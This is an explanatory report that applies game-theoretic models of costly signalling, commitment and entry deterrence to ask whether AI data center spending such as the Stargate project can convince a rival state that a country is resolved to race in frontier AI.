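# AI data center investment as a costly signal of resolve to race

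## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, President Donald Trump announced Stargate at the White House with the leaders of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. Stargate was a new company that would build data centers for artificial intelligence in the United States. In *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the company planned to invest $500 billion over four years, including $100 billion immediately, and promised that the project would secure American leadership in AI. In *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, Trump (2025) said that "China is a competitor, and others are competitors."

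Can a rival government conclude from spending like this that the country behind it will not slow down? Does it see the spending as resolve, as bluff, or as a reason to speed up? All three readings were in print by the following evening. Defense One's *Industry launches $100B AI-infrastructure effort to keep ahead of China* (2025) quoted Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a Washington think tank on technology competition, calling Stargate a significant strategic step. The same article reported Elon Musk's claim that the backers did not have the money, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, flatly denied. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI’s Stargate may be tech’s biggest gamble ever*, worried about a contest of one-upmanship and cited the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, who expected China to have superintelligent AI no more than a year after the United States, regardless of Stargate. These commentators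 are all American, so their views show which readings are possible but are little evidence of how Beijing read the news.

In this report, racing means pushing frontier AI development as fast as possible, and slowing down means holding it back, alone or by agreement. A state's resolve is how much it is willing to bear to keep racing. Rivals cannot observe resolve directly, and a speech about it is cheap talk, because a state with no resolve could make the same speech without sacrificing anything. A costly signal is an act that requires a sacrifice, which makes it less attractive to an unresolved state than to a resolved one.

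### What the money buys

An AI data center is a very large building that holds thousands of computer chips, along with the power supply, cooling and network links that let them work on one task. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, told the White House audience that ten such buildings were going up in Texas, at half a million square feet each. Data centers produce compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train AI models (to build them) and to run finished models for users, which engineers call inference. *Compute at Scale* (2023), a study of the data center industry, treats compute as a necessary input into AI systems and adds that data centers offer a way to estimate what different actors are capable of. A rival would study data centers to make that estimate.

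Compute is less closely tied to racing than the announcements suggest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better algorithms also drive AI progress, so a state might race hard with fewer chips. A state might also own many chips and use them for ordinary services. At the Stargate announcement, for example, Larry Ellison spoke mostly about health records and cancer vaccines.

### The race as a game of chicken

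In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other. A driver who swerves alone loses face, but if neither swerves, they crash. Two states, A and B, are in a similar position if each most wants to race while the other holds back, and most fears that both will race. The table gives A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
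| **A races** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose B believes that A will race with probability *p*. If B slows down, it gets 3 when A slows down too and 2 when A races, which averages 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. If B races, it gets 4 when A slows down and 0 when A races, which averages 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 4*p*. Slowing down is better for B when 3 − *p* exceeds 4 − 4*p*, which means *p* is above one third. At *p* = 0.2, B expects 3.2 from racing and 2.8 from slowing down, so it races. At *p* = 0.5, it expects 2 from racing and 2.5 from slowing down, so it slows down.

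A sends a signal of resolve to try to push *p* over that line. If it works, A gets a payoff of 4 instead of, at best, the 3 from mutual restraint, and B settles for 2 because the alternative is 0.

The threshold of one third comes from two differences in the table. B gains one point by racing if the other state slows down (4 instead of 3) and loses two points by racing if the other state races (0 instead of 2), so the threshold is 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3. It changes with the payoffs. If a mutual race were worth 1 to each side, *p* would have to exceed one half before B slowed down. If a state thought falling behind was worse than a mutual race, it would not slow down at any value of *p*, and the game would no longer be chicken.

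It therefore matters how bad a mutual race is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives one reason to score it lowest: a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to lead to war. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that a mutual race is much worse than slowing down alone. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives as long as its enemy fears retaliation. In the paper's model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that equals people across most tasks), no player can retaliate, and a player who waits does nothing to lower the chance of a global catastrophe. In the table, this would move the payoff for slowing down alone from 2 toward the 0 of a mutual race, because an accident in the racing state would hit both states. If that payoff reached 0,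 a state would gain nothing by yielding, and the threshold would rise to 1. Chicken therefore fits the AI race only if two racers are much more dangerous to B than one.

### Giving up the way out

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a player in such a game can gain by removing some of its own options. He wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller knows the buyer would pay more, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. He would therefore refuse that price, and the seller must either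 accept $16,000 or keep the house.

A driver in the game of chicken does the same thing by locking the steering wheel in plain view. The other driver's *p* then goes to 1, so swerving becomes their only sensible choice.

Schelling described several ways such a commitment can fail. The seller might find the third person and pay for the buyer's release from the bet, so a contractual commitment is weaker than it looks if the parties can renegotiate. A commitment also fails if the other side doesn't see it or understand it. And both sides may commit at once, as in Schelling's example of two bargainers who each mail a binding offer before the other's arrives and end with no sale. Data centers take long enough to build that two states could easily end up in that position, each well into construction before it knows how far the other means to go.

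Schelling applied the idea to military strategy in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). The 7,000 American troops in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but if they had died there, Washington could not have stayed out of the war. Schelling thought this was why the garrison was so effective. It left Moscow with what lawyers call the last clear chance to avoid a collision. The Western commitment to Berlin as a whole was vaguer, and when the Wall went up, Western governments interpreted their obligation leniently and let the Wall stand. The garrison was small and cost little by a superpower's standards. It was effective because Washington had no graceful way out, and a budget figure alone cannot show whether a government is in that position.

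### When a cost reveals something

Locking the wheel changes what a driver can do. The economist Michael Spence studied what an observer can learn about a sender whose options haven't changed. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), he asked how an employer can tell able applicants from less able ones before hiring them. In his example, the less able produce 1 and the able produce 2. Education doesn't affect productivity, but an amount *y* of it costs the less able *y* and the able *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else.

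A less able applicant who gets the education ends up with 2 − *y\**, which is less than the 1 available without it whenever *y\** is above 1. An able applicant who gets it ends up with 2 − *y\**/2, which is more than 1 whenever *y\** is below 2. So when *y\** is between 1 and 2, only able applicants get the education, and the employer who pays them more for it is right to treat it as a sign of ability.

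The result depends on education costing the two groups different amounts. If it cost both the same, they would make the same choice and the diploma would carry no information, however expensive it was. Spence also noted that education can bring returns besides the wage, which the applicant would take into account. The equivalent for data centers is revenue. A state or company that expects to earn its money back has a reason to build that is unrelated to resolve. Spence also distinguished signals, which a sender can choose to alter, from indices, which it cannot. The size of a country's economy is closer to an index, at least in the short run, and a rich country's large outlay may mostly reflect the size of its economy.

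The one-third threshold determines how much imitation is possible before a signal stops affecting B's decision. Suppose B thinks there is a one in five chance that A is resolved, and that a resolved A will race while an unresolved A will slow down. Before any signal, *p* is 0.2 and B races. If only a resolved A would build the data centers, seeing them raises *p* to 1, but if an unresolved A would certainly build them too, *p* stays at 0.2. B breaks even when an unresolved A has an even chance of building, because *p* is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), which is exactly one third. If an unresolved A is more likely than that to build, B keeps racing.

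### Informing and binding

Writers on AI strategy often use "credible" for both signals and commitments without separating the two. A signal changes what B believes about the kind of state A already was, while a commitment changes A's own later options or payoffs so that carrying on becomes A's best choice, whatever kind of state it was before. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly defines a commitment as something that is impossible or significantly costly to go back on, and calls it credible when others believe the actor will follow through. Signals are a wider class. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) includes those that organizations give off in the course of ordinary business, so Beijing could draw conclusions from what Stargate's backers did even if they didn't have Beijing in mind.

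A data center can show that a government is resolved to race, make racing more attractive once it is built, do both, or do neither. Suppose a government pays so far above the market price for a site that only a resolved state would accept the deal, but it could still lease the whole site to a film studio next year. The government has shown its resolve and remains free to stop. Now suppose a company builds purely for profit, as it would have done in any country, but its site is useful only for training frontier models and is cheap to run once built. A rival learns nothing about national resolve from the decision to build, but the finished site makes racing more attractive than before, and that alone gives the rival reason to raise *p*. A state-funded site with no other use and no buyer would do both, while a profitable site that is easy to resell would do neither, even if it cost $10 billion.

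### What the spending has to satisfy

Six conditions must hold for data center spending to make a rival slow down. Two of them are cost, which gives the rival evidence of the investor's resolve, and irreversibility, which commits the investor to racing. Strength in one of these two may partly make up for weakness in the other, but little can make up for a failure in any of the other four.

1. The spending is costly, and costlier for a state without resolve than for one with it.
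2. It is hard to reverse. If the owner can sell the chips, cancel the later phases or rent the halls to someone else, a rival will expect the owner to do so when racing becomes painful.
3. It is attributable to the state. Stargate's initial funders were companies, one of them Japanese and one from the United Arab Emirates, and Defense One observed that Trump took credit for the project without saying what part the government would play. He did promise emergency declarations to speed up electricity supply. Just Security recalled that Joe Biden, a week before leaving office, had signed an order to lease federal sites for the same kind of building, which is some evidence of a purpose that outlasts one president.
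4. It is visible. "We're letting the world know what's happening," Trump said, but what a rival needs to see is the money going out and the exits closing, and a press conference is poor evidence of either.
5. The rival reads it correctly. In 1950 the Chinese government tried to warn that it would fight if American forces went on to occupy all of North Korea. As Schelling tells it, the Americans either did not get the message or did not believe it, and advanced with their forces badly exposed.
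6. The rival's best reply is to yield.

The last condition is the easiest to overlook, because a signal can fully convince a rival of a state's resolve and still not meet it. A rival that is already racing would have to stop, and Schelling thought it much harder to make a state stop something than to keep it from starting, since stopping under pressure looks like submission. The rival also wants to know about more than resolve. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts the standard models of how states signal resolve, with their several types of cost, to study how a state approaching a decisive advantage in AI can show that it would not use that advantage against another's sovereignty, so that the other does not attack first. A government in Beijing or Washington that was fully convinced of its rival's resolve, but not at all of its restraint, would have little reason to settle for the 2.

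## How a cost can make a message believable

Political scientists have mostly studied costly signals in threats of war, usually starting from a model by James Fearon. His paper *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) compares two ways for a leader to back up a threat. The leader can sink costs, which means spending money up front that can't be recovered, for example by mobilizing troops. Or the leader can tie their hands, which means spending nothing at first but arranging to suffer later for backing down. A public promise to fight works this way if voters punish leaders who break such promises.

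### Sinking costs and tying hands

In the game, a defender, A, holds a prize that a challenger, B, may want. Each knows how much the prize is worth to itself but not to the other. Quek (2020) sets out the order of moves in an appendix to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. A first chooses the size of its signal, *m*, which can be zero. B sees the signal and decides whether to challenge. If B doesn't, the game ends and A keeps the prize. If B does, A either fights or gives way. In a fight, A wins with probability *p*, and each side pays its own cost of war.

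In an AI race, B would challenge A by deciding to race too. A would fight by continuing to race, or give way by slowing down. The comparison is loose because B is usually already racing when A sends its signal.

Write *v* for what the prize is worth to A, and *w* for what A expects from a fight, which is *pv* minus A's cost of war. A's payoffs are then:

| | B does not challenge | B challenges, A gives way | B challenges, A fights |
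|---|---|---|---|
| **A has sunk *m*** | *v* − *m* | −*m* | *w* − *m* |
| **A has tied its hands with a penalty of *m*** | *v* | −*m* | *w* |

Suppose the prize is worth 10 to A, A would win half the time, and war costs it 6. A's expected payoff from war, *w*, is then −1, so without any signal A would give way and get 0. If A has sunk 3, it loses that 3 whether or not it fights. It gets −4 from fighting and −3 from giving way, so it still gives way. If A has instead tied its hands with a penalty of 3 for giving way, it gets −1 from fighting and −3 from giving way, so it fights. A sunk cost can therefore show B what A was already willing to do, but unlike tied hands, it doesn't change what A will do. For this reason, Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, calls the function of sunk costs "purely informational".

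Fearon's first result is that leaders never bluff in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. That is, they never send either signal and then give way when challenged. The numbers above show why for sunk costs. With even odds and a war cost of 6, A will fight only if it values the prize at more than 12. Suppose B prefers not to challenge a state that will fight, and holds off only if A has spent 12. If A values the prize at 10, it will not spend 12 to keep it. If A values the prize at 20, it will, because spending leaves it with 8 and fighting would leave it with 4. So only states that would have fought spend the 12.

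Tied hands rule out bluffing in a different way. Slantchev explains that the most resolved leaders can set the penalty for backing down as high as they like, because they never incur it if the other side submits. A leader who announces a smaller penalty looks weak by comparison, and one who matches the large penalty must fight if challenged, so he is no longer bluffing.

The second result is that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. When the signal works, the state that values the prize at 20 keeps the full 20, whereas sinking costs would have left it with 8. But some challengers want the prize so much that they challenge anyway. A state that has only sunk costs may still yield to them, while a state with tied hands fights, even if, like the state in the first example, it would have preferred to yield.

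Fearon treated the absence of bluffing as a puzzle, since leaders in real crises do sometimes bluff. The advantage of tied hands is also in dispute. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states tend to keep their commitments flexible rather than bind themselves. If so, a rival should be slow to assume that a government has left itself no way to stop building.

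### Spending that also helps to win

Mobilized troops cost money, but they also make victory more likely. Slantchev argues that military preparations both sink costs and tie hands, because the state pays for them whether or not it fights and has more to gain from fighting once it has them. Data centers are similar, because they add to the compute a state would use in a race.

When Slantchev built both effects into a model, bluffing reappeared. A state holds territory worth 0.6 to it and decides how much to arm. A rival, who may value the territory at anything from 0 to 1, then decides whether to arm in reply. In one worked case, a war would cost the rival 0.35, and the holder spends only 0.07 on arms. Every rival who values the territory at 0.33 or more spends 0.33 on arms, and the holder gives the territory up. The 13 percent of armed rivals who value it at less than 0.42 are bluffing, because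 they would back down if the holder resisted. The holder doesn't resist, partly because most armed rivals are serious and partly because their weapons have made a war harder for it to win.

Bluffing remains possible when leaders signal resolve by buying arms, because they pay for the arms even if the other side yields. A resolved leader therefore buys only enough to make the other side yield, and an unresolved leader may be able to afford that amount too. In Fearon's game, a resolved leader can instead raise the penalty for backing down until no unresolved leader will risk doing the same.

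In a second case, war costs the rival only 0.01. Nobody bluffs, but the chance of war is 19 percent. Wars occur when rivals who place a moderate value on the territory arm enough to fight but not enough to make the holder yield. Rivals who value it most spend more and get it without a fight. Higher spending therefore does not necessarily mean a greater risk of war.

Another problem is that useful spending may not reveal resolve. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a doctoral dissertation, uses its own model to show that a sunk investment can be a better choice than tied hands because it prepares the state for war in case deterrence fails. That preparation can give governments a reason to mobilize even when they doubt that anyone will heed the signal. A state that doubts its rival will ever slow down might build data centers for the same reason. The data centers would then be a precaution, which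 a cautious state with little resolve might also take.

### Four kinds of cost

A sunk cost differs from tied hands in when the sender incurs it and whether it depends on what the sender does next. The sender pays a sunk cost now, whatever it does later. Under tied hands, the sender incurs a penalty later, and only if it backs down. Quek separated these two differences and found that they allow two more kinds of cost.

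| | Falls due whatever the sender does | Depends on what the sender does |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| **Paid later** | Installment cost | Tied hands |

An installment cost is one the sender will have to pay later, whatever the rival does. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, while guarding it, staffing it and keeping the weapons working are installment costs. The installments can add up to more than the sunk cost. Quek puts the special construction needed to store nuclear weapons at existing local airbases at $384 million in total, and estimates that one such base costs about $260 million a year to maintain.

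Some installments are unavoidable, for instance when dismantling an installation would cost more than keeping it going. The sender could stop paying others. A rival will discount these avoidable installments, and Quek notes that the sender may need to tie its hands in some other way to make them believable. When backers announce a four-year building plan, most of its cost is still to be paid in installments, so how far the plan binds them depends on whether they could stop paying.

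A reducible cost is one that the sender bears now and partly recovers if it carries out its threat. Someone who packs a suitcase during a quarrel has done some of the work of moving out, and the work is wasted only if they stay. Quek describes three ways this happens between states. A government can prepay part of a war by buying weapons it would need to fight it. It can make a future war less painful by building bomb shelters or moving people away from a border. Or it can raise taxes for defense, which is unpopular at the time but looks like foresight if war comes.

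Quek finds reducible costs in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Shortly before Nikita Khrushchev wrote to propose a settlement, Soviet military intelligence told him that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Preparing hospitals is cheap and makes a war easier to bear, though it does nothing to win a battle. Around the same time, Khrushchev also learned that American forces had gone on high alert and might soon invade Cuba, so nobody can say how much the hospital report influenced him.

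In Fearon's game, a reducible cost changes A's last decision as well as B's beliefs. Suppose the state from the first example, which expects −1 from a fight, pays 3 now and gets half of it back if it fights. Fighting then gives it −1 − 3 + 1.5, or −2.5, and giving way gives it −3. It therefore fights, whereas it would give way if the 3 were a pure sunk cost.

### What people believe when they see a cost

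Quek tested all four kinds on 1,707 American adults, whom he recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in December 2017. Everyone read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person then read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. In the sunk-cost version, X had paid the cost and could not recover it whether or not it carried out the threat. In the reducible version, X would get the whole amount back if it carried out the threat and nothing if it did not. Respondents judged how likely X was to follow through, and Quek scored the answers from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The averages were:

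| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high sunk cost made the threat clearly more believable than no cost or a low one (*p* < 0.001 for both). High tied-hands costs also helped, though the evidence is weaker for the comparison with no cost (*p* = 0.035) than with a low cost (*p* = 0.001). For installment costs, the difference between no cost and a high cost could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.147), and the difference between a low and a high cost is borderline (*p* = 0.040). Quek interprets this to mean that people discount future costs.

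A low cost was no better than none for any of these three kinds. The averages fell slightly, though chance could explain the drop. Respondents could see that the scale went up to 10, so they may have taken a 2 as half-hearted. Quek connects this with Fearon's conjecture that a small signal can reveal that the sender lacks the resolve to send a large one.

Reducible costs were the exception. Each increase in cost raised belief in the threat, and all the differences were significant at the 0.001 level. This fits the reasoning about the suitcase, since X could recover its money by carrying out the threat.

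The rows of the table are harder to compare with one another than the columns. At a cost of 0, all four versions describe the same costless threat, yet the averages range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording itself must have affected people's answers. A costless threat in the tied-hands wording scored higher than an extremely costly one in the sunk-cost wording. The gain from no cost to high cost within each row is a safer comparison. It is 0.85 for sunk costs, 0.46 for tied hands, 0.35 for installments and 1.84 for reducible costs.

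A hypothetical story like this has several limits as evidence. Quek deliberately kept it sparse and left the countries unnamed so that respondents' views of real states would not affect their answers. Respondents knew exactly how much X had paid and whether it could get the money back, while a government watching a rival has to estimate both. They had nothing at stake, and they reported a belief without having to decide whether to withdraw. X also had no reason to pay except to back up its threat, whereas those who build data centers usually have other reasons.

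### Whether the receiver gives way

*Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three controlled experiments in which one player could pay to signal resolve and another chose whether to acquiesce. Players randomly given high resolve were more likely to pay this sunk cost, as the theory predicts. Receivers, however, gave way equally often whether or not the sender had paid, although senders had expected the payment to sway them.

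The cost in at least two of those experiments was low, a 2 on the scale from 0 to 10, and the 2017 survey also found that a sunk cost of 2 had no effect. A larger cost might have worked, but that only partly defends the theory, because Quek had chosen payoffs under which even a cost of 2 should have let receivers who reasoned as the theory assumes tell resolved senders from unresolved ones.

Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, found that both sunk costs and tied hands raised estimates of a country's resolve, among decision makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament, as well as among the public. The decision makers differed a lot in how credible they found the signals. Their general outlook on foreign policy explained these differences, but their military or political experience did not. The same data center program might therefore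 persuade one faction in a rival government and leave another unmoved.

These findings are compatible with Quek's games if a signal can raise a receiver's estimate without changing what the receiver does. In the game of chicken with a threshold of one third, a rival could triple its estimate from 10 percent to 30 percent and still race, because 30 percent is below the threshold.

Evidence from actual conflicts points the same way for sunk costs. In *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (2014), Fuhrmann and Sechser studied whether a nuclear power protects its friends better by stationing nuclear weapons on their soil, which they treat as a sunk cost, or by forming a formal alliance, which ties its hands. Formal alliances with nuclear states appeared to deter attacks, and the stationed weapons added nothing. *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014), their shorter account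 of the research, identifies 23 publicly known deployments between 1945 and 2000 and reports that host countries were about as likely to be attacked as others.

This is a historical comparison, not an experiment. If nuclear powers sent weapons mainly to the allies in most danger, those allies would have faced more attacks than average without them, so the totals could fail to show a real benefit. The weapons also aren't a clean example of a sunk cost, because, as Quek points out, they involve costs paid in installments. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that an expensive installation impresses an adversary more than a public promise does.

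People may also need less evidence to believe a hostile message than a conciliatory one. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, respondents took the mobilization of even a small part of an army as credible evidence of aggression, but did not see the withdrawal of a large part as conciliatory. If foreign officials react similarly, a modest buildout might convince them that the builder is hostile, when the builder wanted to convince them that it will not slow down.

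### When the signal pays for itself

In Fearon's model, a sunk cost benefits the defender only by changing what the challenger believes. A data center also earns money, which may be the main reason to build it.

Suppose a building program costs 100. If it makes the rival slow down, the slowdown is worth 60 to a resolved state and 30 to an unresolved one. The two states face the same cost but value the reward differently, which can sort them just as well as the different costs that Spence's able and less able applicants faced for the same reward. Each state builds if the slowdown is worth more to it than the program's net cost, which is 100 minus the commercial returns it expects.

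| Expected returns | Net cost | Resolved state's gain if the rival slows down | Unresolved state's gain if the rival slows down | Who builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | −10 | −40 | Neither |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | −20 | Only the resolved state |
| 80 | 20 | 40 | 10 | Both |
| 110 | −10 | 70 | 40 | Both |

Building shows that a state is resolved only when returns are between 40 and 70. Below that range, the program is too expensive even for a resolved state. Above it, an unresolved state can afford to build too. A rival that sees the building can therefore conclude that the state is resolved if returns are 50, but learns nothing if they are 80.

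The last two rows differ in whether the state keeps building once the rival stops reacting. If returns are 80 and the rival works out that anyone would build, it has no new reason to slow down. The program then loses 20 and achieves nothing, so a state that was building only to send a signal would stop. If returns are 110, the program makes money whether or not the rival reacts, so construction continues. The rival is then watching an industry pursue a profit, and a program ten times as large, with ten times the revenue, would be no better as evidence of resolve.

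In practice the rival doesn't know what returns the builder expects. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that they are 80 and a 20 percent chance that they are 50. A resolved state would build in both cases, and an unresolved one only when returns are 80. So the rival expects a resolved state to build for certain and an unresolved state to build 80 percent of the time. If it began with a 50 percent belief that the state was resolved, then after seeing the buildout its belief is

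0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.556,

or about 56 percent. For the buildout to raise its belief to 80 percent, the rival would have to think that an unresolved state would build only a quarter of the time.

A second and third program would not help much either. If returns are 80, an unresolved state will build all three for the same reason it built the first. The rival can't treat them as three separate pieces of evidence, so its belief stays at about 56 percent until it sees something that a profitable market would not explain.

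Spending is therefore stronger evidence of resolve when it looks less profitable. A government that pays for a large site after private investors have turned it down gives its rival better evidence than a company that builds a site of the same size with customers already waiting. A minister who tells voters that the data centers will pay for themselves also gives the rival reason to think that a country without the resolve to race would have built them.

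Whether an investment signals resolve depends on the return the builder expected when it committed the money. If a company borrows heavily because it believes demand will soar, and then goes bankrupt, its investment showed optimism, and the later loss does not make it a signal of resolve. A government may also knowingly pay for an unprofitable site because it wants construction jobs in a particular region, which an unresolved government might want just as much. The rival has to rule out such motives before it can count the loss as a sacrifice made for the race.

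Revenue can also make continued racing more believable, if the owner earns it only while the country races. In the table, the owner earns its returns whether or not the country slows down, as it might by running existing models for customers. If the returns came only from continued racing, say from selling access to ever more capable models, the outlay would be a reducible cost, because slowing down would mean forfeiting the revenue. An unresolved state might still build, so the rival would learn little about the state's initial resolve but would have more reason to expect the racing to continue. Quek's respondents found threats most believable under a high reducible cost, even though the sender got everything back by following through.

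### The four types applied to AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies Quek's four types to AI. Its examples of tied hands include public commitments to test AI models and votes in international bodies. It lists licensing requirements for algorithms and large investments in testing and evaluation facilities as sunk costs. Continuing verification of AI systems is an installment cost, and investment in models that are easier to interpret is a reducible one. The case studies cover military AI and autonomy, AI that respects democratic values, and how companies develop and release large language models.

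In all of these examples, the sender wants others to believe that it will behave responsibly, not that it will race. Data centers appear in an example of restraint, where CSET counts tools to account for how their owners use AI chips among the installment costs. The four types could also apply to a state trying to prove that it will race. CSET also warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. Both warnings matter more for a commercial building boom than for a testing pledge, because a company that signs a pledge at least intends others to notice it.

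## How capacity already built changes later choices

In Fearon's model, a sunk cost doesn't change what the sender does next. By that logic, a government that has spent $100 billion on data centers faces the same decision about slowing down as one that has spent nothing.

Past spending on a data center can change a state's later choices because a finished site costs much less to run than to build. Suppose a year of frontier training is worth 30 to a state, building the site costs 40, and running it for the year costs 10. Before construction, the state compares 30 with 50 and doesn't start. Once the site is finished, the 40 is spent whatever the state does next, so a rational state compares 30 with 10 and carries on, even though the whole venture leaves it 20 worse off than if it had never begun.

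With these numbers, a state that foresaw all this would build only if the finished site also changed its rival's behavior. In the 1970s, economists worked out how factories could have this effect.

### How a factory can keep a competitor out

Spence (1977) argued in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* that existing firms keep newcomers out by having enough capacity to make entry unprofitable. Capacity deters entry partly because it is irreversible. Dixit (1979) studied the simplest case, with one established firm (the incumbent) and one possible entrant, in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, which appeared in a journal the following year.

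Suppose both firms sell the same product, and its price is 120 minus their total output. Each unit costs 20 to produce and needs capacity that costs another 20. When a firm decides how much to produce, each unit therefore costs it 40 if it still has to build the capacity, but only 20 if the capacity is already built, because it can't recover the money it spent on building.

To maximize profit, each firm subtracts its unit cost and its competitor's output from 120 and produces half of the result. If neither has built capacity and each has a unit cost of 40, each produces 26.7 and the entrant earns about 711 before the cost of entry. If the incumbent builds capacity of 40 in advance, it produces 40, the entrant produces 20, and the entrant earns only 400 before the cost of entry. With an entry cost of 500, the entrant would have made 211 if the incumbent hadn't built, but now it would lose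 100, so it stays out.

The incumbent produces more because capacity it has already built lowers its running cost. Against an entrant producing 20, it produces 40, but it would produce only 30 if it still had to buy the capacity. The entrant can predict the higher output without trusting anything the incumbent says. The table shows what happens after entry for several amounts of capacity. Earnings are after capacity costs but before the entrant's entry cost.

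| Capacity built beforehand | Incumbent's output | Entrant's output | Price | Incumbent's earnings | Entrant's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 26.7 | 66.7 | 711 | 711 |
| Incumbent has 40 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 800 | 400 |
| Incumbent has 60 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| Both have 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 444 | 444 |

If the entrant stays out, the incumbent sells its 40 units at a price of 80 and earns 1,600. It would have built 40 even with no competitor, because that is the most profitable size for a monopolist here. The entrant is still right to stay out, but it can't infer from the factory how determined the incumbent is to keep others out, just as rivals can't infer resolve from a data center built purely for profit.

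Capacity that a firm has already built can keep its output high even when the firm is losing money. In an example from *Strategic Business Behavior and Antitrust* (Holt and Scheffman, 1988), an incumbent makes an irreversible investment that cuts its running costs, and a competitor enters anyway. The incumbent now loses money whatever it does, but it loses the least, $1, if it produces 1.5 units. It would lose $1.50 if it cut back to 1 unit or expanded to 2. So it produces 1.5 units and lets the price fall, whereas without the investment it would have cut back to 1 unit and made room for the entrant.

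### Capacity that would stand idle

Spence thought that capacity could deter entry even if part of it sat idle until a competitor entered. Suppose the incumbent builds capacity for 60 units and threatens to use all of it if anyone enters. An entrant that believed the threat would plan to produce 10 units and expect to earn 100, so an entry cost of 300 would keep it out.

The threat fails because the incumbent wouldn't want to carry it out. If the entrant produced 10, the incumbent would earn more by producing 45 than by producing 60. The entrant would then produce more and the incumbent less, until the incumbent produced 40 and the entrant 20, the same as if the incumbent had built only 40 units of capacity. The extra 20 units would cost the incumbent 400 and achieve nothing. The Athens University of Economics and Business lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* trace Spence's result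 to an equilibrium that was not subgame-perfect, meaning it relied on a threat nobody would carry out when the time came. Dixit's version allows only threats that the incumbent would want to carry out.

Capacity therefore changes the entrant's choice only if entry costs between 400 and 711. If entry costs more, the entrant stays out even if the incumbent has built nothing, and if it costs less, the entrant comes in however much the incumbent builds. The University of Ferrara's *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, lecture slides on Dixit's model, sets out the same three outcomes in general form. By this logic, a state gains nothing from data centers that it would lack the electricity, engineers or desire to use once its rival had decided to race.

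Idle capacity can be useful when demand is growing. Robles (2000), in *Demand Growth and Strategically Useful Idle Capacity*, points out that an entrant may accept early losses to gain a foothold in a growing market. To keep the entrant out, the incumbent may need enough capacity for the larger future market, and some of that capacity will stand idle at first. If demand for compute is rising quickly, a half-empty data center may not be a bluff, because its owner may well want to use all of it in two years.

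### Where data centers differ from factories

Once a data center's chips and power are in place, another training run costs the owner electricity, staff time and the revenue the same chips could have earned from inference. The electricity and staff cost little compared with construction, but the lost revenue could be large.

In the opening example, a year of training was worth 30 and cost 10 to run. Suppose the owner could instead earn 25, after running costs, by serving existing models to customers. Training now costs 35, including the forgone 25, which is more than it is worth, so the owner stops training and sells inference. The site is as busy as before, but it no longer contributes to the race. Built capacity therefore commits its owner to using the chips, but to racing only if training is their best use. An agreement that halted new training but left existing models in service might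 cost the owner very little, whereas an agreement to switch the chips off would cost it the 25.

The commitment also weakens with time. A pigment factory can run for decades, but chips lose value faster, and an owner that has to replace them must decide again whether to pay for capacity.

The entrant in Dixit's model stays out because it would lose 100. A government that valued having its own producer at more than 100 could cover the loss. States buy fighter jets and run space programs that no private investor would fund, so low profits are unlikely to keep a state out of a technology it considers vital to its security.

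A rival that is already in the race has also paid its entry cost. In the table, an entrant that has already paid the 500 earns 400 by staying, so the incumbent's capacity makes it smaller but doesn't drive it out. If both firms have built capacity of 33.3, both stay, and each earns 444 instead of the 711 it would earn if neither had built in advance. Holt and Scheffman note that strategic investment depends on moving first, and that in their example it would not be profitable if the competitor had already entered.

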